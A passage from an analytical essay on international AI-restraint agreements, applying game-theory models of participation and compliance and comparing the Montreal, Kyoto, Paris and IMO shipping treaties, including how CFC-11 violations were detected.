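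In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) therefore let safe developers slow unsafe ones, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. This punishment also slows the safe developer. The next table applies Han and colleagues' formula to the race above, assuming that both developers lose the same amount of speed.

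| Speed that each side loses | Lowest risk at which punishers do better than unsafe developers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1.0 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

At a loss of 1.0, the punisher stops and the violator continues at a third of its former speed. At 1.5, neither can finish the race, and punishment covers the whole range in which developers need it. The gain may not last, because once everyone is safe, punishers do no better than safe developers that never punish. If the number of punishers then falls by chance, unsafe development can return.

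A safe developer can instead speed up other safe developers, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. This helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 0.5 and the recipient gains 1.0, the lower limit falls from 78% to 67%. With a loss of 1.5 and a gain of 3.0, it falls to 44%. Rewards also encourage free riding, since a developer does best by accepting help and giving none. Han and colleagues find that punishment usually works at least as well as rewards in the range where developers need an incentive, except when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more.

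When the risk is below 33%, however, punishment that is effective and puts little burden on the punisher suppresses fast development that would have benefited the developers, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the risk is unknown and that penalties are more effective when it is clearly high.

That advice is doubtful for frontier AI because the model leaves out harm to people outside the race. If a setback also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the prize, unsafe development would be worse overall at any risk above about 3%, rather than 33%. Much less unsafe development would count as harmless innovation, so a regulator unsure of the risk would have more reason to accept some lost progress.

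The length of the race also matters. When it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so developers' choices depend on the income they earn along the way. Fines can then work, but safe conduct can also become so common that developers pass up risks worth taking. A government would therefore need to know whether laboratories are competing for sales or for a decisive breakthrough.

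Influencing a few central companies may also be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race on networks in which a few developers had many more connections than the rest. Unsafe conduct became much less common in both short and long races, but it hardly changed on a regular grid, where everyone had the same number of neighbours. The simulations had between 100 and 1,024 participants, so they are a weak guide to the handful of frontier laboratories.

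### Relaxing or leaving an agreement

A country may refuse to accept restraint if it sees no way to end it. Finke surveys earlier treaties and finds none that defines when it has served its purpose and can end. Most instead set a duration and rules for withdrawal.

| Treaty | Length | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | 2 years | Japan gave notice |
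| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has given notice twice |

Several arms treaties let a member leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but each member judges this for itself. When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, many other members refused to recognise its departure.

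Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement that caps the compute used in training. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members could leave and resume their own work before the outsider caught up. The notice period would need to be shorter if construction became faster, and could be longer if governments could track chips well enough to detect the outsider early.

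Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could reach the frontier, partly because he considers the Washington Naval Treaty relatively successful. But Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most violations. Making a treaty hard to leave may lead members to break it secretly instead, without the warning that an open withdrawal gives the others.

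The cap could also rise as the danger falls, but it is hard to write a test of the danger that is both accurate and easy to check. A council of experts might judge the risk well, but governments could disagree with its verdict. An absence of serious incidents is easier to observe, but it is weak evidence about more capable systems, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Finke also describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

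Finke proposes postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This means that restraint ends by default. A government that wanted to race could block the conditions, refuse an extension and wait. Companies would also prepare for the restart. If their compute kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, they would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. Keeping the cap in force until the parties agreed to raise it would prevent restraint from ending by default, but fewer governments might sign.

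New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows the risk of a fixed end date. Its limits could lapse without either country breaking the treaty or giving notice. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violations. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without a binding replacement.

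## How many parties an agreement can hold

Rules about leaving an agreement apply only to the states that joined it, and a state that never joins has no promises to break. Whether states join (participation) is therefore a separate problem from whether members do what they promised (compliance).

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that almost every country joined the United Nations climate convention and that compliance is perfect, but the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions. He argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and demand a large change in their behaviour, all at once. Trying to improve one of these usually makes the others harder to achieve. Stiffer penalties, for example, lead members to ask for weaker obligations.

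Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty able to deter states from staying out can also deter members from cheating, because the worst violation is to behave like a state that never joined. This reasoning fails if cheating is secret. In Gan's payoffs, a government that openly refuses restraint gets 1.0, because its rival races too, while one that signs and then secretly breaks the agreement gets 3.2. Compliance is therefore the harder problem between two leading powers, though participation becomes harder as more states come to matter.

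### Three signatories out of ten

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce and found that they could achieve little. A publication by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through the simplest case. N identical countries share an environment, and each can cut (abate) its pollution. Each unit of abatement by any country is worth b to every country. A country that abates q units pays cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If total abatement is Q, that country's payoff is bQ − cq²/2.

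A country acting alone abates until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in benefit. The next unit costs cq and brings b, so the country abates b/c. If k countries sign an agreement and maximise their joint payoff, each unit brings them kb in total, so each signatory abates kb/c. Outsiders still abate b/c. In units of b²/c, a signatory's payoff is then N − k + k²/2 and an outsider's is N − k + k² − ½. The table gives the results for ten countries.

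| Number of signatories | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

If all ten countries cooperate, each gets 50, more than five times what it gets without an agreement. But a country that left while the other nine kept cooperating would get 81.5. Whether an agreement is stable depends on how a signatory's payoff compares with an outsider's payoff when there is one fewer signatory. One of four signatories gets 14 and would get 15.5 by leaving, so an agreement of four is unstable. One of three gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so an agreement of three can hold if countries join when they are indifferent.

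A country that leaves an agreement with k members saves (k² − 1)/2 in abatement costs. It loses 2(k − 1) in benefits, because both it and the remaining members abate less. The loss is at least as large as the saving only if k is 3 or less, whatever the values of N, b and c. With ten members, a country that leaves saves 49.5 and loses 18.

An agreement among three of the ten countries achieves only 12% of the total gain from full cooperation. Compared with having no agreement, each signatory gains 2 and each outsider gains 6, so every country would prefer others to form it.

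### What the result depends on

The limit of three comes from a particular set of costs and benefits. The FAO reports that with a different cost function the limit is two, and that when every unit of abatement costs the same, nobody signs. If extra abatement becomes less valuable as the total rises, a stable agreement can include any number of countries, from none to all, but large agreements form only when full cooperation would add little. In all these cases, an agreement of this kind does little to solve a problem that many countries share.

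The model also assumes that a country thinking of leaving expects every other member to stay. If it expected its departure to lead others to leave until only three members remained, it would compare 50 with 15.5 and stay.

When a member leaves, the others can respond only by abating less, and only by as much as suits them. Repeated dealings would allow harsher punishments, but the repeated version of the model in Barrett's 1994 paper, in which the parties can renegotiate, is no more encouraging. As shown earlier, two patient parties can sustain full restraint even if they can renegotiate, but Barrett notes that this may be impossible with three or more.

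Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, observes that the standard model cannot explain widely joined treaties such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He lists changes to the model that might explain them, including payments between countries and minimum-participation clauses.

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. If the ten countries set the minimum at ten, each would get 50 if all signed and 9.5 if any refused, so all would sign. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, note that these clauses are especially common where the incentive to free ride is strong. But the other countries may not stick to the clause. If nine had signed and the tenth refused, the nine could get 41.5 each by going ahead anyway, instead of 9.5 by giving up. The tenth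 country can work this out and may refuse to sign in the hope of getting 81.5.

Side payments alone don't raise the limit of three countries. When a fourth joins, the first three gain 2.5 each and the newcomer loses 1.5, so they could compensate it. But each of the four could then get 15.5 by leaving, so keeping them all would take 62, and they have only 56 to divide. Payments are more useful when countries differ, for example to attract a poor country that would gain little from the treaty itself.

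A treaty can also promote a technology that becomes more valuable as others adopt it. Suppose each of ten countries can install a system for auditing data centres, which costs it 4 and brings it 1 for every other country that has the system and accepts the results. If fewer than four others have the system, a country does better without it. Once more than four have it, the country will join without pressure, and if all ten adopt it, each gains 5. Shared standards often spread in this way, but restraint would do so only in the assurance game.

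Domestic politics may slightly increase the number of countries that join an agreement. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models politicians who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to consume more while in office. A treaty lets them commit their successors to sustainable policy, so more countries sign, particularly where politics is unstable and polarised. The effect is strongest when little of the harm crosses borders, which makes it less relevant to AI.

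### Tariffs on outsiders

In the ten-country example, full cooperation holds only if a country that stays out loses at least 31.5. Trade penalties are one way to impose such a loss. Barrett points out that they can turn joining a treaty into a coordination problem, in which each country prefers to join once enough others have.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested the idea in a model of 15 regions. Club members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%, searched for memberships that no group of regions would want to change, and found that no region joined without a tariff.

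| Carbon price, per ton of CO₂ | Emissions cut if all regions join | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions join at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | All join at about 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | At 5%, the club gets over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

If the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined, membership without a tariff on outsiders would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, the United States is $44.1 billion a year better off as a member than as an outsider, because it avoids other members' tariffs and collects its own. The threat of a tariff is credible because a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it by lowering the price it pays for imports. At a carbon price of $100, membership costs far more but the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before,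 so many regions would rather pay the tariff than join.

The model excludes payments between members because bargaining over money can break up a coalition. If three regions split a surplus of 300 equally but can change the split by majority vote, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110 to form a new majority, and a majority can overturn any division in this way.

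Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate against the club's tariffs, and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. Hagen and Schneider drop this assumption in *Boon or Bane?* and find that retaliation breaks up a club that is small when it introduces tariffs, but that tariffs can bring in the remaining countries if the club is already large enough. In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, they add that the club needs both Europe and the United States, and that the damage to trade can cause large losses even if membership grows.

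Barrett raises the question of legitimacy, since somebody has to decide what each country owes and how severely to punish refusal. A penalty that enforces an unfair treaty may only start a trade war. Nordhaus himself warns that a club could damage the open trading system. He also notes a problem that matters for AI. If damage becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold, different groups of countries could each do enough to avoid it. A coalition might then survive if one country left, but not if several joined and left together. In experiments, groups did even worse when they didn't know where the threshold was.

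### The states that count in AI

Few states can train frontier AI systems, and in Barrett's model an agreement works best when few countries matter. The table shows the results of his formulas for groups of different sizes.

| Countries that matter | Countries in the stable agreement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
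| 10 | 3 | 12% |
| 20 | 3 | 3% |

The United States and China would be in the first row, but this doesn't mean that they will cooperate. The model assumes that members keep their word and that everyone can see who has left, which is what verification has to achieve.

An AI agreement also depends more than a pollution agreement on which states join. Each ton of pollution that one country avoids helps everybody, whatever the others do. But much of the danger from AI comes from the most advanced developer, so a single frontier state outside the agreement could undo most of what the members achieve.

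Paradoxically, this may make frontier states easier to keep in an agreement. In Barrett's example, nine countries would carry on without the tenth, so their threat to abandon the treaty if it leaves is not credible. In Gan's payoffs, a government whose rival is racing does better by racing too. A clause that made restraint conditional on every frontier state taking part would therefore be credible, and a frontier state that refused to sign would face racing rivals rather than benefit from their restraint.

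A state far behind the frontier faces no such threat, because members would hardly give up their agreement over a country that could not catch up for years. It could benefit from the others' restraint while it built its own capacity. Finke's proposed notice period is designed for a case like this.

The number of parties that matter to an agreement will probably grow. As developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, the inspectors' search becomes harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more actors also become able to breach an agreement. Smaller companies and owners that Epoch AI could not identify already hold about 3.4 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips it counted.

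Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let newcomers build on work that others have paid for. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it only becomes so after someone modifies it, or if it can substantially help someone build a more dangerous one. He classes the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse. A state that refuses inspection can still accept it later, so a treaty can start without some reluctant states, but its members need to agree early on which models they will release.

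### Work that moves to non-members

Restrictions in one country can push the restricted activity into another. When some countries limit emissions, polluting industries grow in the countries that don't. Economists call this leakage. A limit on AI training could have the same effect. A company could build its next data centre in a country outside the agreement, and Barnett thinks researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate with monitoring. He adds that governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts.

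Leakage makes membership more expensive and staying out more profitable. A small state with cheap electricity and no AI programme of its own could gain a great deal by hosting someone else's. Barnett thinks members could manage a few such states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or by threatening force. But if non-members acquired enough untracked hardware, the system of tracking chips would become unworkable.

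If the three leading laboratories in a country agreed to slow down, some of their researchers and customers might move to a fourth laboratory there. A government can prevent this by applying the same limit to every laboratory on its territory, but researchers and customers could still move to laboratories abroad.

Barrett observes that leakage also makes penalties on outsiders more credible. A country that stops trading with another usually hurts itself too, but it has a reason to carry out the threat if the trade would have helped a competitor take over its industry. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to non-members. They would lose sales but also prevent restricted training from moving abroad. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, and only one would restrict non-members'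 access to rented computing power.

Nordhaus's results suggest that losing access to chips might be enough to make a state register its data centres and report incidents. It might not make a state give up advanced AI for decades, because a stricter treaty requires members to give up more while the penalty for staying out remains the same. The penalty would also have less effect on a state that makes its own chips.

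### Two powers, every state or the middle powers

The AI Futures Project's Plan A begins with the United States and China. Barrett's model supports this, because an agreement can achieve all the gains from cooperation when only two countries matter. Nordhaus finds in a similar model that countries pair off by size, the largest with the second largest, and suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China may be an example. Two parties also have fewer terms to settle, and each knows whom to blame for a violation.

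But a bilateral agreement does not by itself address relocation or new entrants. It may also lack legitimacy. When Britain brought climate change to the United Nations Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry because they wanted it kept in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. States outside a deal between Washington and Beijing would bear part of the risk without a say in the deal's terms, and might be less willing to refuse relocated work.

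Scher and colleagues want every country to join their draft treaty. Finke's view that the risk falls on all of humanity supports including everyone, and wide membership would leave developers fewer places to move to. But negotiators might weaken the terms to attract members. Barrett finds that countries can still free ride in a treaty that everyone joins, with every member doing too little. For climate change he nevertheless prefers a broad, shallow treaty to a narrow, deep one, since the total cost of cutting emissions falls as more countries take part. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because a shallow treaty that let the frontier states keep racing would leave most of the danger in place, however many others had signed.

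The order in which states join may matter more than the final number. Hagen and Schneider's threshold suggests that members should not penalise outsiders until the core group is large. For AI, that group would need to include the states that train frontier models and those that supply the chips. Penalising outsiders before China had joined could drive China to retaliate and build up its own chip supply.

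The case for a coalition of middle powers rests on their suppliers. Middle powers are states that do not lead in AI but have some influence over those that do. Advanced chip production depends on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, which are two of the three makers of high-speed memory. Together these countries could put pressure on both leading powers by supplying them only if they accept limits. The coalition's own restraint would add little, because its members have no frontier training to stop.

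Such a coalition would be hard to hold together. Taiwan relies on American support for its defence. If South Korea stopped selling memory, the third producer, Micron, which is American, could take some of the business. Chips already in use would keep working, so a supply ban would slow the leading powers without stopping them. In a less ambitious agreement, middle powers would refuse to host training that the United States and China had restricted at home. This would require less sacrifice from them and would close off the places where that training would be most likely to move.

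## Why some cross-border pollution treaties held and others failed

Barrett's model predicts that a treaty joined by many countries will achieve little. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a major exception. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and it has nearly ended the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Later treaties on greenhouse gases, which also cause harm across borders, have achieved far less.

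### The Montreal Protocol

The protocol's first limits were modest. Industrialised countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries had ten years longer. In 1990 the members agreed to stop using these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Members could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, so no country could escape a stricter schedule by failing to ratify it.

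The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had little reason to free ride on the Montreal Protocol. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

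Costs were low partly because substitutes were expected soon, though in 1987 they were not yet on sale for most uses. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had said in 1986 that it could develop them in around five years if there was a market, and the treaty created one. DuPont also expected regulation at home and preferred rules that bound its foreign competitors as well.

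China and India had more reason to stay out. They used few CFCs per person, and both planned to bring refrigerators to millions of households. They held back until rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since paid in more than $4 billion.

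The protocol also penalized countries for staying out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. An outsider therefore risked losing its suppliers and export markets unless it could show that it was keeping to the limits. Members had little reason to hesitate over the restrictions, because they kept CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty.

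Members that fall behind go before a committee of ten countries, which can offer help, issue a caution or recommend suspending some of the treaty's benefits. A government can report itself, as Russia did in 1995 when it warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted Russia's CFC exports and tied financial help to its progress. Foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. This case supports using both help and punishment, though there is a dispute over which of the two violators need.

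### The return of CFC-11

The protocol's hardest test came after CFC production had supposedly ended. Members had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, since 2006, so the remaining emissions should have come from old foam, which leaks the gas slowly.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported measurements from remote stations that did not fit this account. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and only about half as fast after that. According to a simple model of the atmosphere, emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes.

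A change in winds high in the atmosphere could also have slowed the decline. Montzka and colleagues ran more detailed models with recorded weather and found that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. There were other signs of new emissions. Most emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between it and the southern hemisphere had grown by 50%. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 had also begun to carry industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia. Demolishing old buildings would have released the gas too slowly to explain the rise, so the most likely cause was unreported new production.

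A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) located much of the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to trace the air mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as they recount in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounts for 40–60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The source of the rest is unclear, and The Conversation (2019) noted gaps in the network of stations that detect regional emissions.

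Air samples could trace the emissions to a region but not to individual factories. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and *The New York Times* reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, in part because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their average before the rise. A companion paper found that global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

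| Date | Event | Time since the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Emissions start to rise | – |
| May 2018 | Scientists publish evidence of the rise | About 5 years |
| May 2019 | Scientists trace much of it to eastern China | About 6 years |
| 2019 | Eastern China's emissions return to their earlier level | About 6 years |
| February 2021 | Scientists publish evidence of the fall | About 8 years |

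The official reports showed almost no production throughout. Independent measurements exposed the violation, and taking them did not require the consent of the country where it occurred.

The delay did limited damage. The excess of 13,000 tonnes a year was less than 4% of peak CFC-11 emissions, which were about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. If the excess was the same every year from 2013 to 2018, it totalled 78,000 tonnes, or about a year and a half of emissions at the rate before 2013. Foam made with the illegal gas will leak for decades, but the ozone layer can still recover, though somewhat later.

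The members imposed no trade penalty on China. Exposure seems to have been enough, probably because the culprits were private firms breaking Chinese law and Beijing had little to gain from protecting them. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government deliberately broke a treaty.

### Kyoto and the postponed penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union. The limits were meant to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level on average. China and India had no limits, and the United States signed but never ratified. The countries with binding limits produced less than 30% of the world's emissions. Japan and Russia refused new limits for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the share covered by binding limits fell to about 15%.

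On paper, the Kyoto Protocol had a tougher penalty than most environmental treaties. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for each excess tonne. A country with a limit of 100 tonnes in both periods that emitted 110 in the first would owe 13, so its second limit would fall to 87. Over five years, the extra 30% is equivalent to interest of about 5.4% a year.

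The country could escape the penalty because governments had not yet negotiated limits for the second period. If it expected to owe 13, it could insist on a new limit of 113, which the deduction would bring back to 100. It could also refuse to take part in the second period, or fail again and carry a larger debt into a third. Barrett has long pointed out that nothing enforced the penalty itself. A government could also leave the protocol with a year's notice.

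Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced that Canada would withdraw from the treaty, saying that compliance would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' emission permits. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended, and Canada paid no penalty.

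The countries that stayed all met their limits, some by buying permits. Many in eastern Europe met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Downs and colleagues warn against taking this kind of compliance as a sign of success. World emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The amendment that created the second period came into force only on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

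### Paris and the promises countries choose

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with targets that each country chooses for itself. Each country reports on its progress and, every five years, makes a new pledge that is supposed to go further than the last. Governments also review their collective progress every five years. A country must submit a pledge but does not have to fulfil it, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone.

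Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but their pledges add up to too little. By November 2025, only 64 countries had submitted the new plans due that September, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). Inger Andersen, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), said that the pledges had fallen short in all three rounds.

UNEP measures the shortfall every year. Its October 2026 report put 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines greenhouse gases by their warming effect. UNEP no longer thinks warming can be kept to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot, so it compares the pledges with the lowest peak it considers still possible, 1.7–1.8°C.

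| Year | Cut needed from the 2025 level | Cut if countries fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes even if countries also fulfil pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, according to UNEP's text as reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The gap is 6 billion tonnes for a path that keeps warming below 2°C.

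The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, first in November 2020, before rejoining in February 2021, and again in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated that the second departure would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, which was 70% of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The gap between pledges and policies appeared to narrow in UNEP's 2026 report, but mainly because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

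The Paris Agreement may still have done some good. Since 2016, world emissions have grown an average of 0.8% a year, less than half the earlier rate. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) adds that solar capacity has grown seven times faster than experts expected when governments adopted the agreement. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown Paris caused, because solar power became cheap for other reasons too.

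### The shipping framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, tried to return to binding rules. Its net-zero framework would apply to ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). From 2028, ships would have to cut their emissions per unit of fuel energy. A ship that missed only the stricter of two limits would pay $100 for each excess tonne, and one that missed both would pay $380 for each tonne above the less strict limit. The money would reward ships that used cleaner fuels and help poorer countries.

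This design was in some ways stronger than Kyoto's or Paris's. Ports can inspect any ship that calls, so a shipowner could not avoid the rules by registering in a country outside the agreement. The rules would also come into force 16 months after adoption unless enough countries objected.

Governments approved the IMO's Net-Zero Framework in April 2025, but in October they voted 57 to 49 to postpone its adoption for a year. The American administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), and in March 2026 it asked the IMO to drop it. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers also opposed the framework, while the European Union, China, Brazil and small island states supported it. The two camps were of similar size in the talks of April and May 2026, according to *IMO Climate Talks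 Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026). The American government said that the states in favour of considering alternatives included Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's ships.

The latest round ended on 4 December 2026 without a deal. The IMO postponed adoption again, to October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Meanwhile, governments will consider a weaker outline, which would need approval in April before it could replace the original. No carbon price can start before 2029, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*.

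The outline starts with a single limit, which would later split into two, but gives no figures. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that the outline would also let a company that missed the limit invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, so the company might profit from missing it. The original text is still formally available, but *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) calls its adoption unlikely.

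### Explaining the difference

Four treaties are too few to isolate what made some hold and others fail, especially since the Montreal Protocol had several advantages at once. Comparing them can still rule out some simple explanations.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris | Shipping framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes at the time | In development, affordable | Mostly expensive | Cheap for some electricity | Scarce and expensive |
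| Producers | A few chemical companies | Very many | Very many | Many shipowners and fuel suppliers |
| Cost of staying out | Trade ban | None | None | Ports would apply the rules anyway |
| Scientific evidence | Strong but incomplete | Strong but incomplete | Very strong | Very strong |
| Outcome | CFCs almost gone | Few emissions covered | Pledges far too small | Not adopted |

Of the factors that might explain why some treaties held and others failed, scientific certainty explains the least. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British researchers had reported in 1985. The evidence on climate change was much firmer when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, yet their commitments were weaker. Proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole arrived within a year of the Montreal Protocol's signing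 and did help governments to tighten the treaty.

Having few producers made it easier to negotiate the ozone treaty and watch the factories, but it isn't enough by itself. A few large economies produce more than half of all greenhouse gases, and they have not agreed on binding cuts. CFCs originally had few producers too, but unknown plants in China later made CFC-11.

The trade ban probably helped to bring in hesitant countries, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Multilateral Fund, since China and India joined after both were in place. The ban was easy to threaten because the largest economies already wanted the treaty. In the shipping talks, the largest economy opposed the rules and threatened their supporters. Trade penalties favour whichever side has more economic power, and that side may oppose the agreement.

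The balance of national costs and benefits fits the cases best. CFCs did great harm and had affordable substitutes, so the leading consumer gained from cutting its use even if no other country did. Ships have few alternatives to oil, and oil exporters would lose income if ships found one. Solar power fits this explanation too, because countries adopted it quickly once it became cheap, even though they faced no penalty for refusing. But substitutes depend partly on policy, as DuPont's did, and they have to stay attractive. The foam makers in China went back to CFC-11 when it was cheaper.

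### How AI training compares

A handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips, as a handful made CFCs before the Montreal Protocol. Governments could therefore control the supply and refuse chips to countries outside an agreement, at least until better algorithms make it possible to train advanced models on a few hidden chips. A laboratory that expects strict rules at home also has a reason to want the same rules for its foreign rivals, as DuPont did.

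An agreement on AI training lacks the favourable balance of costs and benefits that the Montreal Protocol had. The United States would have gained by giving up CFCs alone, whereas in Gan's game a government does worse by holding back alone than by racing. A more capable AI system also has no obvious substitute. Narrower systems might provide many of the medical and commercial benefits at less risk, and a treaty could increase demand for them, but they would not give a government the strategic advantage it fears losing. Compensating the follower for complying, as the Multilateral Fund did, is harder when the most useful compensation is computing power.

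The Montreal Protocol's gradual tightening is easier to copy. Members of an AI agreement could start with a loose compute cap and lower it by a vote that binds everyone, without waiting for each country to ratify the change. The Kyoto Protocol shows the danger of leaving the next limit to later negotiations, because the penalty for breaking the last limit depended on the next one.

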